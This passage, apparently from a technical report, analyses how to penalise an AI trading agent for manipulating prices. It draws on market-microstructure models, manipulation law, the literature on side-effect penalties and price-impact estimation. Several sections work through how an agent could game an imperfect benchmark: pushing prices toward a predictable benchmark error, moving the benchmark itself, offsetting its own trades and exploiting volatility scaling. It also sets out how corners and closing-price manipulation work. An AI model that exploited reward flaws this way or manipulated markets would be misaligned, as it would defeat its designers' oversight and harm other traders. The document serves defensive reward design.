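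The no-order price is also ambiguous in this model. The market maker raises the price after heavy buying because an informed trader might be behind it. If it knew that no such trader existed, it would leave the price at $100 whatever the total order. Suppose the uninformed traders happen to buy 10,000 shares and the observed price is $110. If the informed trader had simply stayed out that day, the price would have been $105, a gap of $5. If the market maker had known that there was no informed trader, the price would have been $100, a gap of $10. The two gaps are the same only on average over many days.

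A trader who knows nothing about the share but holds contracts that pay $20,000 for every dollar its price rises has the same best order as the informed trader, 10,000 shares.

| | Informed trader | Trader with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average price | $105 | $105 |
| Gap | $5 | $5 |
| Expected value of the share | $110 | $100 |
| Average profit on the shares | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
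| Average profit on the contracts | none | $100,000 |
| Average total profit | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The order, the price, the gap and the total profit are identical, although one trader moved the price closer to value and the other moved it further away. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Carpenter, 2012) quotes a similar remark by Kyle and Viswanathan that a legal and an illegal scheme can involve the same behaviour and differ only in the trader's intent.

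Waiting to see whether the price falls back may not show soon enough to be useful whether it was artificial. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, describes a model by Kumar and Seppi in which the price change lasts because market makers cannot tell a manipulator's orders from informed ones. He finds the same pattern in gasoline futures on the days when, according to a 2008 CFTC enforcement action, the trading firm Optiver pushed settlement prices. On most of those days, the price moved in the direction of Optiver's trades and stayed there long after the trading ended.

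### Whether an artificial price can be defined without intent

In a 1991 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that the law should stop trying to define manipulation. They rejected defining it as interference with supply and demand, because a manipulator's order is itself demand. They also rejected defining it as forcing a price to an artificial level, because that requires an independent idea of the right level, and a trade that moves a price may be moving it toward that level. They concluded that only the trader's state of mind could identify manipulation. On their account, a manipulator trades in order to move the price, does not believe it would otherwise move that way, and profits only from having moved it.

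Those conditions separate the two traders in the table, and each concerns what a trader wants, believes or knows. Fischel and Ross did not think such conditions could support a workable ban on real trades. They also expected traders to be deterred from manipulation even without a ban, since a buyer who pushes a price up pushes it down again when selling. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, quote their conclusion that "the concept of manipulation should be abandoned".

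The legal definitions support much of the first half of this argument. In 1982 the CFTC held, in a case called *Indiana Farm Bureau*, that the accused must have had the conscious object of causing a price that did not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. A federal appeals court wrote in 2013 that there is no manipulation "without intent to cause artificial prices". *CEA Manipulation Law Webinar* (2019), a set of lawyers' slides for the futures industry's trade association, FIA, presents these passages alongside a 2018 ruling on the trading firm DRW, which held that intent to affect prices is not enough. Intent therefore means intent to cause an artificial price, and a price is artificial if the forces behind it were not legitimate. An explanation of what makes those forces illegitimate is likely to refer back to the trader's purpose.

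Securities law has the same feature. Fox and colleagues observe that the first half of the main US provision, which covers creating active trading in a security or affecting its price, would apply to virtually any trading strategy. Only a clause about the trader's purpose narrows it.

The second half of Fischel and Ross's argument is weaker, because a buyer with outside exposure need not worry much about pushing the price down later, when the contracts will already have paid out. Fox and colleagues treat this as a separate type of manipulation, which they call open market manipulation with an external interest. They would ban a trading strategy only if it can be distinguished from acceptable ones, does social harm, fits the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", can be profitable often enough to matter, and can be prohibited in practice with more benefit than harm. They count deterring honest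 trades as one of the harms, and a gap penalty with a high weight would do badly on that point.

Fox and colleagues judge harm mainly by how a strategy affects price accuracy and liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Kyle and Viswanathan had earlier suggested calling a strategy manipulative only if it damages both. By that definition, the informed trader in the table is not manipulative, since the price became more accurate. Fox and colleagues find the definition too narrow, because a strategy can improve one a little while damaging the other a great deal. Using either approach in a reward meets the problem that Summers and Black described, because price accuracy means closeness to value.

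Pirrong disagrees with Fischel and Ross. He defines manipulation as intentional conduct that drives prices away from their competitive level, and insists that a real manipulation distorts prices rather than just moving them. He argues that this distortion can be measured separately from intent, at least when it comes from market power.

His main case is the corner. A futures contract obliges the seller to deliver a commodity, such as wheat, at a named place by a certain date, unless the seller buys the contract back first. Suppose one trader holds contracts for far more wheat than is stored at that place, and insists on delivery. The sellers must either bring in wheat from further and further away, at a rising cost, or buy back their contracts at the trader's price.

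A corner has effects that ordinary demand would not. The expiring contract becomes expensive relative to contracts for later months, because traders expect the shortage to end, and wheat at the delivery point becomes expensive relative to wheat elsewhere. Traders ship wheat in during the corner and ship it out again afterward. During American cotton corners in 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool to the United States and then back to England. In a competitive market, the price for immediate delivery is low relative to later delivery when warehouses are full, but in a corner it can be relatively high even when they are full. Pirrong counts 124 manipulations through market power in the United States between 1867 and 1921.

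To measure the distortion, he uses data from before the alleged manipulation to estimate how the suspect price normally moves with prices for later months, other places and related products. He then adds up the moves that this relationship doesn't explain. He has applied the method to the trading firm Ferruzzi's soybean positions in 1989. But a corner also affects the comparison prices. It lowers prices for later months, because the extra stocks will have to be sold, and raises prices in places from which sellers draw supplies. Comparison with later months therefore overstates the distortion and comparison with other places understates it, so if his theory holds, the true figure should lie between the two estimates.

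Pirrong (2010) claims more generally that economists can prove or disprove manipulation charges, drawing partly on his own experience in manipulation litigation. For corners, the physical evidence makes this claim convincing and Fischel and Ross's objection much weaker. But the agent that buys 50,000 shares before the close leaves no unusual shipments or emptied warehouses to examine. The remaining evidence is that the price rose while the agent was buying, which also happens when an informed trader buys.

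### What a legitimate trader would have done

The innocent-conduct price would avoid the difficulty in Kyle's model. The informed trader's purchase is legitimate, so the price after it is the innocent-conduct price and there is nothing to penalize. The trader with contracts would not have bought if trading legitimately, so the whole $5 counts as artificial.

It is hard to decide what legitimate trading would have been. In the closing-price example, the innocent-conduct price is $100.10 if the broker buys the client's 20,000 shares in the last ten minutes. But a careful broker might have spread the order over the whole day. If price impact fades within minutes, most of it would then have gone by the close, and the innocent-conduct price would be only a little above $100.00.

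The agent may also have had an innocent reason to buy all 50,000 shares. Contracts that pay $1 million for every dollar of the closing price give their holder the same exposure as a million shares. When they expire, a holder who wants to keep that exposure has to buy shares, and buying at the close is sensible because the purchase price will be near the contracts' settlement price. If this is why the agent bought, the innocent-conduct price is $100.40 and the agent did nothing wrong. The three explanations cover the full 40 cents in dispute, and choosing between them means deciding why the agent bought.

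Ledgerwood and Carpenter suggest looking for uneconomic trading, meaning trades that lose money on their own and make sense only because of a position elsewhere. On average this separates the two traders in the table, since one earns $50,000 on the shares and the other loses $50,000. It is less reliable on a single occasion, because the informed trader also loses money whenever uninformed buying pushes the price above $110, which happens about one time in six. Traders can also have legitimate reasons to accept a loss. A broker filling a client's order expects to pay more than the starting price, and a company that buys insurance against a price rise expects to lose a little on it.

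Unlike a court, the designers of a trading agent could train a second agent on the same data with a reward that leaves out the contracts, run it in the same simulated market, and use the resulting price as the innocent-conduct price. Comparing two programs is clearer than inquiring into motive, but it still builds in a view of legitimate purpose, because the designers decide what the second agent's reward contains. An agent rewarded only for trading profit may learn to push prices, as Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent did, and its behaviour would then count as innocent. The second agent would also have no reason to replace expiring contracts with shares, so an honest purchase of that kind would look like manipulation.

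### Which errors designers can check

Designers can check the average effect of the agent's orders because they control when it trades. Suppose buying 10,000 shares in five slices raises the price by 10 cents, while the price typically moves 20 cents over the same four minutes. The agent decides to place 1,600 such orders on separate occasions, and a random draw cancels half of them before they reach the market. The two groups differ only by chance and by the agent's trading, so the difference between their average price changes estimates the average effect, with a standard error of about 1 cent. With a 10-cent effect, this test would reject an impact formula that predicts 5 or 15 cents.

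The test requires the firm to give up 800 trades it wanted to make, and it relies on the effect of one order having faded before the next begins. Designers can also run it separately for quiet and busy days, though an estimate from a quarter of the orders would have a standard error of 2 cents.

Designers cannot check an order's effect on the price on a single occasion, because the order either went to the market or did not, and they see only one of the two prices they need. Suppose a formula always puts the effect at 10 cents, when it is really 2 cents on half of the occasions and 18 cents on the other half. If designers know what distinguishes the occasions, such as the number of shares on offer, they can test the two groups separately and correct the formula. If the difference depends on something they do not record, such as how many other traders were about to sell, the formula will pass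 a test of its average but be wrong by 8 cents every time the agent is penalized. A simulator can produce both prices, but only for simulated occasions.

The same experiment could test an estimate of the innocent-conduct price if the random draw cancelled only the orders that someone had labelled illegitimate. It would measure how those orders affected the price, but it could not show whether the labels were right.

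## How an agent responds to a penalty based on an imperfect benchmark

An inaccurate benchmark can still discourage an agent from moving prices. How well it works depends on the size of its errors and on whether the agent can predict them. One way to assess a benchmark is to calculate which behaviour earns the most reward under it, since training moves the agent toward that behaviour even if the agent never fully reaches it.

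### How far the agent pushes the price

Suppose an agent's outside exposure to a closing price is L dollars per dollar. Just before the close it buys shares and raises the price by m dollars. Each further cent costs more than the last, because the agent has to buy more shares and overpays by more on all of them. If impact is proportional to size and the agent later sells at the original price, the total cost is c × m²/2, where c is the number of shares it takes to move the price by a dollar. The benchmark captures a share b of the true gap, so the penalty is k × b × m. The agent's reward is

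L × m − c × m²/2 − k × b × m

Pushing the price a little further pays as long as L − kb, the gain per dollar of push after the penalty, exceeds c × m, the extra cost. The agent therefore stops at

m = (L − kb)/c

or doesn't push at all if that is negative.

Suppose the agent has an outside exposure of $1 million per dollar, the penalty weight k is 800,000, and c is 10 million, so that moving the price by one cent takes 100,000 shares. This market is far deeper than the one in the earlier closing-price example, where 50,000 shares moved the price by 40 cents. Without a penalty, the agent pushes the price up by 10 cents, spending $50,000 to gain $100,000 on the contracts. The push shrinks to 2 cents with a perfect benchmark, for which b is 1, and to 6 cents with a benchmark that captures half the gap.

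A wrong assumption about how fast the agent's impact fades can easily produce a value of b near one half. If the impact in the five-slice purchase does not fade but the designers assume a half-life of two minutes, their formula attributes 5.6 of the 10 cents to the agent, and b is 0.56.

If b were always 0.5, the designers could double k and get back to a push of 2 cents. But b depends on how the agent chooses to trade. Suppose it can also raise the price with orders that it cancels before they execute, which a benchmark built on executed trades misses completely. Suppose this costs four times as much for a given push, and that the two effects add together. Without a penalty, the agent raises the price by 10 cents with purchases and 2.5 cents with cancelled orders, and the benchmark captures 80 percent of the total. With the penalty, purchases contribute 2 cents and cancelled orders still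 contribute 2.5, so the benchmark captures only 44 percent. If designers measure a benchmark's accuracy on orders from before the penalty, they will overestimate how well it works afterwards. They would have to repeat the previous section's test with randomly cancelled orders on the trained agent.

The penalty also works less well as the exposure grows. With a perfect benchmark and k at 800,000, it reduces the agent's push by 8 cents at any exposure. This cuts the push from 10 cents to 2 cents when the exposure is $1 million per dollar, but only from 30 cents to 22 cents when it is $3 million per dollar.

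This matters more if the agent can also decide how many contracts to hold. Its best total reward is (L − kb)²/2c. With a perfect benchmark, tripling the exposure from $1 million to $3 million raises that reward from $2,000 to $242,000. Without the penalty, it would rise ninefold, from $50,000 to $450,000. The penalty lowers the reward at every level of exposure, but it makes a single large position much more attractive than several small ones. The agent earns $20,000 in total from ten closes with an exposure of $1 million each, and over $4 million from one close with an exposure of $10 million.

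### Random errors

A benchmark that is right on average can still deter very little. Suppose the estimated gap is the true gap m plus a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and that the agent cannot predict. If the estimated gap comes out positive, a further push increases the penalty. If the error has put the benchmark above the observed price, a further push brings the two closer together and reduces the penalty. On average, each extra dollar of push costs the agent

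k × (2Φ(m/σ) − 1)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve draw is below x. When the push is much larger than the typical error, this is close to k. When the push is a tenth of the typical error, the estimated gap is positive 54 percent of the time and negative 46 percent of the time. The two cases nearly cancel, leaving a deterrent of about 8 percent of k, or $64,000 per dollar of push instead of $800,000.

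With an exposure of $1 million, the agent's best push is 2 cents if the benchmark has no error and 4.7 cents if the typical error is 5 cents. If the benchmark is the pre-trade price, the errors worked out earlier give a best push of 7.6 cents after four minutes of trading, when the typical error is 20 cents, and 9.3 cents after an hour, when the error is about 80 cents and the penalty has almost no effect.

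With a typical benchmark error of 20 cents, the agent pays an average penalty of about $128,000 even if it doesn't move the price. If the penalty applies only to periods in which the agent trades, this acts as a fee for trading. The agent with $1 million of exposure can make at most $50,000 by pushing the price, so it stays out of the market. An agent with an honest order worth less than the fee would also stay out. An agent with $3 million of exposure pays the fee and pushes the price up by 24 cents.

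One remedy is to penalize the square of the gap. The average of the squared estimated gap is m² + σ², so the error adds the same amount whatever the agent does, and the incentive not to push is as strong as it would be without the error. With a weight q on the squared gap, the agent's best push is

m = L/(c + 2qb²)

Setting q to 20 million gives the same 2-cent push as before when the exposure is $1 million and the benchmark is perfect. The table compares the two penalties without random errors, with pushes in cents.

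| Outside exposure per dollar | No penalty | Absolute gap, b = 1 | Absolute gap, b = 0.5 | Squared gap, b = 1 | Squared gap, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| $1,000,000 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| $3,000,000 | 30 | 22 | 26 | 6 | 15 |

The squared penalty remains more effective than the absolute penalty as exposure grows because it reduces every push by the same proportion. However, it never stops a push completely, and it heavily penalizes large honest orders. An honest order that moves the price by 1 cent incurs a $2,000 penalty, compared with $8,000 under the absolute penalty, but one that moves it by 10 cents incurs $200,000 instead of $80,000.

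Benchmark error also makes the reward very erratic. With a typical error of 20 cents, the agent is charged an average of $800,000 just for trading, and about one time in twenty the error alone costs it more than $3 million. Pushing the price earns the agent at most $100,000 on its contracts, so it would have to average over a great many rounds of training to learn from these rewards that doing so is a bad idea.

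### Errors the agent can see

An agent that can predict the benchmark's error has a reason to move the price even if it holds no contracts. Suppose the benchmark is 3 cents above the market. If the agent does nothing, the absolute penalty is 3 cents × 800,000, or $24,000. If it buys 300,000 shares to push the price up to the benchmark, it pays no penalty and the purchase costs $4,500.

Such an error could arise from a formula that overestimates how long price impact lasts. After the agent sells shares, the formula still corrects for a depressed price when the real effect has gone, which puts the benchmark above the market price. The agent's own sales cause the error, so an agent that observes its recent trades can learn when to expect it.

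The agent is willing to push the price towards the benchmark by up to k/c, so raising the penalty weight k makes this worse. The limit is 8 cents at the current weight and would be 16 cents if the designers doubled it to deter an agent with contracts. A squared penalty doesn't remove the incentive. With q at 20 million, the agent still pushes the price 2.4 of the 3 cents towards the benchmark.

Crediting the contracts as though the stock had closed at the benchmark, the alternative to a penalty described earlier, removes the incentive to push the price. But an agent that knows the benchmark will be 3 cents too high can hold contracts that gain $1 million for each $1 rise in the stock and collect $30,000 of reward for money it never made. It would learn to hold contracts whenever the benchmark errs in their favour.

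The agent may also be able to move the benchmark. Suppose the designers predict the stock's price from a related share, and moving the prediction costs twice as much as moving the stock's price by the same amount. With an exposure of $1 million, the agent's best plan is to buy both shares, raising the price and the benchmark together by 3.3 cents. The estimated gap is then zero, so the agent incurs no penalty and makes about $16,700, compared with $2,000 when it cannot move the benchmark. Participants in electricity markets have exploited similar estimates, as a later section describes.

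Designers might want to divide the gap by the stock's recent volatility, so that a 10-cent gap counts for less on a turbulent day. But the agent could then influence its penalty by changing measured volatility. In the scheme against volatility-following funds described earlier, Nicolai and Risteska find that the trader can push the price up and back without a large position, and that this works best in calm markets, where a small jump raises measured volatility by the largest percentage. An agent with a volatility-adjusted penalty could use the same trades to make its own gap count for less.

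### Comparing with the start, with inaction or with the last step

AI safety researchers have met a similar, more general problem. To keep an agent from damaging things its reward doesn't mention while it does its task, they penalize it for changing its surroundings compared with a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the choice of baseline can itself lead an agent to learn harmful behavior. At each step, their agents receive the task reward minus β times a measure of how far the current state is from the baseline state. The gap penalty has the same form, with k in place of β and the benchmark as the baseline.

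The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid-based simulation of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who will eat it. The agent's task is to walk to a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it touches the dish. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state has a reason to prevent it. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

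Using the pre-trade price as the benchmark creates the same incentive. The agent sees the starting price and the current one, so it knows the benchmark's entire error. When news moves the price, the agent can reduce its penalty by trading against the news. Suppose the price typically moves 20 cents before the penalty applies, k is 800,000, and the agent holds no contracts. The agent will push the price back towards its starting point by up to 8 cents, and by 6.7 cents on average. This is two-thirds as far as the unpenalized agent with $1 million of exposure pushes it. The agent's trading makes the price less accurate because it holds back a justified change.

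Another choice is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It works well in the sushi restaurant, since the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. It fails in another simulation, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

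The no-order price is an inaction baseline, and it can reward a trading agent for offsetting the effects of its own trades. Suppose the agent has bought a million shares, which raised the price permanently by 10 cents, and it pays a penalty of $10,000 per minute for each dollar between the actual price and the no-order price. With 300 minutes of trading left, the purchase will cost it $300,000 in penalties. Selling a million shares from the firm's own holdings would push the price back down at a cost of $50,000. If the agent bought because it knew the shares were worth more, the sale undoes the improvement in the price. If it bought to raise a price that determines payments on its contracts, it can sell as soon as the payment is fixed, before much of the penalty has built up.

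Krakovna and colleagues recommend a stepwise baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in only the last step. The agent is therefore penalized for each change once, when the change happens. In their vase simulation, none of the penalties that used this baseline led to offsetting. A trading agent would be penalized once for the price rise each purchase causes. Selling to undo the rise would bring another penalty, so the agent would gain nothing by it.

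Comparing outcomes after a single step misses effects that appear later. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt does no damage at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by projecting both situations forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and comparing the projections. An impact formula makes this easy. If a purchase lifts the price by 2 cents and the effect has a half-life of five minutes, the total price gap is about 14 cent-minutes, and the designers can penalize the agent for all of it when it buys. If the purchase sets off buying by other programs ten minutes later, the designers need a simulator that reproduces those programs' reactions.

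If every order is penalized separately, a market maker that buys and sells all day would receive a penalty for each purchase and each sale, even though together they may have almost no lasting effect on the price.

The definition of doing nothing also matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it is not penalized, because the crash in the comparison would have spilled the coffee too. A trading agent that does nothing leaves its existing orders in the market. If it placed a large order a minute ago to mislead other traders, the comparison price already includes that order's effect, so the agent is penalized only for the moment it placed the order.

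These results come from simple learning agents in small grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. They computed what would have happened without the agent from a perfect model of the environment, which a trading agent's designers would not have. They also chose the best of eight values of β for each penalty, using a hidden score of how well the agent did what its designers wanted. Nobody can calculate that score in a market, so a trading agent's designers would have to choose k without it.

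In another of their simulations, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either to a place from which it could be moved back or into a corner where it would be stuck. When the penalty was at its maximum for any irreversible move, however small, the agent chose the corner because that route was shorter. A flat fine for gaps would have the same flaw. If the agent with $1 million of exposure pays $30,000 for any gap above 1 cent, it makes $9,500 by stopping at 1 cent but $20,000 by pushing the price the full 10 cents and paying the fine.

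### Exposure and the depth of the market

Without a penalty, the push is L/c, the agent's exposure divided by the depth of the market. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, studies what determines this ratio when contracts settle at the price of an auction for the underlying good. Contracts are often much larger than the trading behind their reference prices, by a factor of about 3 to 50 in the markets he compares. The published price for natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel was based on about 1.4 million units of gas traded in a week, while outstanding futures tied to it exceeded 75 million units for many delivery months.

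In his illustration, a trader holds futures on 10 million units of gas when the price is $3 a unit. The trader overpays for 2 million units it does not need, which raises the reference price to $5 and gains it $20 million on the futures.

Zhang finds that contract markets can be much larger than the underlying market without creating strong incentives of this kind, provided that the underlying market is competitive. A trader's capacity share is its share of the whole market's willingness to buy more when the price falls and sell more when it rises. In his model, a trader buys more of the good for each extra unit of contracts, in an amount roughly equal to this share, so a trader with a tenth of the capacity buys about a tenth of a unit more. To raise the price further, it has to buy what all the other traders are willing to sell.

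From this he builds a manipulation index, which is the total volume of contracts times the largest capacity share, divided by the volume traded in the underlying market. The index is a rough upper limit on the fraction of underlying trading that comes from manipulation. According to Chicago Booth's *The Two Big Strategic Mistakes That Investors Make*, Zhang suggested treating a market as potentially vulnerable when the index is above 0.7. He had little concern about London gold, cattle futures and Brent crude oil, but he was concerned about the Houston gas futures. Even if the largest trader there had only a tenth of the capacity, the figures above would give an index of more than 5. That may be too high, because the index should include only contracts held by people who also trade the gas.

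An agent's designers could use such an index to decide in which markets a penalty would do more good than harm. In a deep, competitive market with small contract positions, L/c is so small that the agent has little reason to push the price, and a penalty would mostly fall on honest orders. A thin market with large contract positions has the same problem as the closing-price example, where the penalty weight that deterred the scheme also blocked the client's order.

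A later version of *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) also lets traders choose their contracts. Some buy more than they need to cover their risks because they expect to move the settlement price in their favour, and in some settings this excess can grow without bound. Zhang treats the build-up of very large positions as a sign of manipulative intent and shows that position limits can reduce the distortion and, in some cases, benefit every trader.

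Such a limit also repairs the main weakness of a fixed penalty. If the benchmark captures at least half the gap and k is 800,000, an agent whose exposure can never exceed $400,000 per dollar has no reason to push the price. The designers must estimate the worst plausible value of b and count contracts held elsewhere in the firm if those also enter the agent's reward.

Zhang defines manipulation as the effect of a trader's contracts on its trading in the underlying good. He suggests asking whether the trades would have made sense for a profit-seeking trader who held no contracts. His model suits this test because all its traders know what the good is worth. Pirrong (2021), in *Comments on Anthony Zhang's Competition & Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, points out that models of this type usually leave out traders with private information. When some traders know more than others,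 the test has the problem that Kyle's model showed earlier, since an informed purchase and a manipulative one can be the same size.

### Reference prices that are harder to move

Another way to weaken the incentive is to change the reference price. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) study how an administrator should calculate a reference price from reported trades when some traders gain from distorting it. In their model, each trade's weight depends on its size. A trader can report a distorted price at a cost proportional to both the size of the trade and the size of the distortion. The trader gains from the distortion if their exposure to the reference price, multiplied by the trade's weight, is greater than the cost per unit of distortion.

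The administrator can rule out manipulation completely only if the largest exposure is at most the number of trades, times their average size, times the cost of distorting one unit by a dollar. With ten trades averaging half a unit and a cost of 1, the largest exposure can be at most 5. Duffie and Dworczak think this condition is likely to fail in practice. Their main example is LIBOR, an interest rate that determined payments on an estimated $200 trillion of contracts, although banks did very little of the lending it was supposed to measure.

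Even where the administrator can prevent all manipulation, doing so may not be worthwhile. To deter manipulators, it has to give small trades very little weight, because small distorted trades are cheap. But small honest trades carry information, and ignoring them makes the reference price less accurate. The best formula therefore tolerates some manipulation. It gives small trades little weight and larger trades more, but the weight levels off so that traders with huge exposures can't dominate the reference price.

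In one numerical example, the best formula leaves 28 percent of traders manipulating, with an average squared error of 0.142. If traders can split their orders without detection, that formula no longer works, because several small trades would count for more than one large one. The best choice is then the volume-weighted average price, which weights each trade by its size. It cuts manipulation to about 7 percent of traders but raises the squared error to 0.19. Gap penalties face a similar trade-off between deterrence and accuracy.

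A gap penalty can leave less manipulation when contracts settle on an average price. Suppose the contracts pay according to the average price over six ten-minute intervals instead of the closing price, and the effect of a push fades before the next interval. The agent has to push in all six intervals to get the full benefit, and each push earns a sixth as much. Without a penalty, it raises the reference price by 1.7 cents instead of 10. With a penalty on the gap in the average, and a benchmark that captures half of that gap, it raises the price by 1 cent instead of 6. If the effect of a push is permanent, averaging doesn't help, because the agent can push once at the start and raise the price in all six intervals.

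*Principal Trading Arrangements* (Baldauf, Frei and Mollner, 2021) also favours averages over closing prices. It studies a client who hires a dealer to trade a large position, and finds conditions under which the client's best contract guarantees a volume-weighted average price. A contract at the closing price generally can't be the best.

Researchers disagree about the weights. Jarrow and Li (2022) conclude that weighting by volume encourages manipulation, because volumes are random and the weights give a large trader more influence over the result. They find that an equally weighted average discourages it. They assume a competitive market in which the large trader's orders are hidden among everyone else's, while Duffie and Dworczak model traders who each choose whether to distort their own trade. Which result applies to a market depends on whether a trader can increase a price's weight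 by trading more at that moment, as the agent buying heavily before the close would.

The designers of a trading agent usually can't influence how an exchange calculates its reference prices. But they can decide which contracts the agent may hold, and they could exclude those whose payouts depend on a price set in a few minutes of thin trading.

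## How accurately trading data reveal an agent's own effect

Designers estimate an agent's price impact from how prices moved while the agent, or traders like it, were trading. Other causes usually move prices much more than those orders do.

### How many orders a measurement takes

Suppose the agent buys 1 percent of a day's volume in a $100 stock that typically moves 2 percent a day. Under the square-root law, with its constant Y set at 1, the purchase raises the price by 2 percent × √0.01, which is 0.2 percent, or 20 cents. Over the same day, news and other traders typically move the price by 2 percent, or $2, in either direction. Because the agent's effect is only a tenth as large, the price still falls on about 46 percent of the days when the agent makes such a purchase.

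Averaging over N orders reduces the standard error to 200/√N basis points.

| Orders averaged | Standard error (basis points) | Two standard errors either side of a true effect of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −380 to 420 |
| 100 | 20 | −20 to 60 |
| 400 | 10 | 0 to 40 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 16 to 24 |

It takes about 400 orders to distinguish the effect from zero, and about 10,000 to estimate its size to within a tenth. An agent that sends one such order each trading day would need 19 months to collect 400 and 40 years to collect 10,000.

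An agent's effect on the price is easier to measure when it trades quickly. Under the square-root law, the purchase moves the price by the same 20 basis points whether it takes an hour or a day, but in one hour of a six-and-a-half-hour day the stock typically moves only about 78 basis points. About 60 one-hour purchases are then enough to distinguish the effect from zero. In general, the number of orders needed is 4 divided by the agent's share of volume while it trades, which is 400 orders at a share of 1 percent and 40 at 10 percent.

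These numbers apply to the price just after the last purchase. It is much harder to measure how quickly the effect fades, because the effect shrinks while the noise grows. If half the effect of a one-hour purchase at the open is left at the close, detecting that remainder takes 1,600 orders instead of 60.

Designers who can't wait that long can pool order data from many stocks and traders. This works if one formula fits all the data once order size is expressed as a share of daily volume and impact as a share of volatility.

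### What large samples show

Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005), in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, pooled US stock orders that Citigroup executed between December 2001 and June 2003. From 682,562 orders they kept 29,509, all in large companies and for at least 0.25 percent of daily volume. For each order they recorded the price before the first trade, the average price paid, and the price half an hour after the last trade. They found that the transient part of the impact had gone by then.

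"Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact" keeps the permanent and transient parts of the Almgren–Chriss model but raises the trading speed in each to a power. Almgren and his coauthors estimated the transient exponent at 0.600 with a standard error of 0.038, so they rejected a square-root law (an exponent of 0.5). They estimated the permanent exponent at 0.891 with a standard error of 0.10. They set it to 1, partly because the data couldn't rule that out and partly because only a proportional permanent impact passes the round-trip test. With the exponents fixed, the standard error was about 13 percent of the permanent coefficient and 4 percent of the transient one.

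These are precise estimates of an average, but they're little help in estimating the impact of a single order. The formula explained less than 1 percent of the variation in impact between orders. The average order cost its client 0.04 percent, while the middle half of orders ranged from a gain of 0.11 percent to a cost of 0.19 percent. Even for the stocks that appeared most often, fits to a single stock weren't significant enough to be useful.

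Almgren and colleagues also excluded orders that clients wanted executed at the close, because such trading is too uneven for their model. They don't claim accuracy for orders above a few percent of daily volume. A designer who used their formula to penalize an agent for pushing the price at the close would be applying it to a kind of order they left out.

Much larger samples have since favoured the square root. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every account trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated consecutive market orders in the same direction from the same trader as one parent order. They kept stocks with more than 100,000 parent orders, and counted a stock twice if it appeared both before and after a change of trading system. In the resulting 2,299 cases, the exponent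 averaged 0.489, with a standard error of 0.0015 and a standard deviation of 0.071 across stocks.

The same estimation, run on artificial prices that obeyed the square-root law exactly apart from random moves, again gave an average exponent of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Noise therefore accounts for most of the spread across stocks and for the small shortfall from 0.5. Exponents estimated separately for 1,293 active traders were also consistent with 0.5, though much more scattered.

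This is strong support for pooling, at least in Tokyo. It also shows the limits of one stock's data, since an exponent estimated from more than 100,000 parent orders is still uncertain by about 0.06. The law's constant is less certain than its shape. It averaged 0.842 across stocks and 1.501 across traders, so the estimated impact of an order of 1 percent of volume is either 17 or 30 basis points. Sato and Kanazawa leave open why the constant varies between stocks.

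### When the trader's forecast gets into the estimate

All these studies measure how far the price moved, on average, in the direction of the order. Traders buy when they expect a rise, so they may have foreseen part of that move rather than caused it. Statisticians call this confounding, in which a hidden cause, here the trader's information, affects both the orders and the price.

Suppose that on the days when the agent buys, the stock would have risen by 10 basis points without it, and its purchases add another 20. The designers attribute the whole average rise of 30 basis points to the agent and overestimate its impact by half. More data make the estimate more precise without removing this bias, so after 10,000 orders it is still 30 basis points, with a standard error of 2. A reward that uses this estimate penalizes good forecasting. On an average buying day, the price goes from $100.00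 to $100.30 and the formula sets the benchmark at $100.00, although the price would have been $100.10 without the agent's orders. The agent is therefore penalized for a 10-cent rise that it predicted but did not cause.

Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, built a synthetic market in which they could set how strongly hidden information moved the price. When the information had no direct effect on the price, an ordinary regression of price on order flow underestimated the true impact by about 43 percent, because the price responds to orders with a lag. At the strongest setting, it overestimated the impact by about 68 percent. They point out that data on prices and orders can't identify the true effect if the information is hidden and nothing outside the market varies the orders. Their neural network does better in the synthetic market because they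 trained it on many markets of that type, which amounts to assuming the general form of the answer in advance.

The bias can also have the opposite sign. An agent that offers to buy slightly below the market price gets its shares mostly when the price falls, so its purchases appear not to raise the price. Concerned about this, Almgren and colleagues refitted their formula without partly filled orders, but the coefficients hardly changed.

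Two studies suggest that forecasts contribute little to the average pattern. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, reports that the law holds even for the small pieces of a parent order, once the market has had time to absorb them. The paper treats this as evidence that impact is mechanical, meaning that it comes from how markets absorb orders and not from what traders know. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) builds artificial parent orders from public trade records, and these show the same square-root impact and fading as real ones. No trader planned the artificial orders, so no single trader's forecast can explain the pattern.

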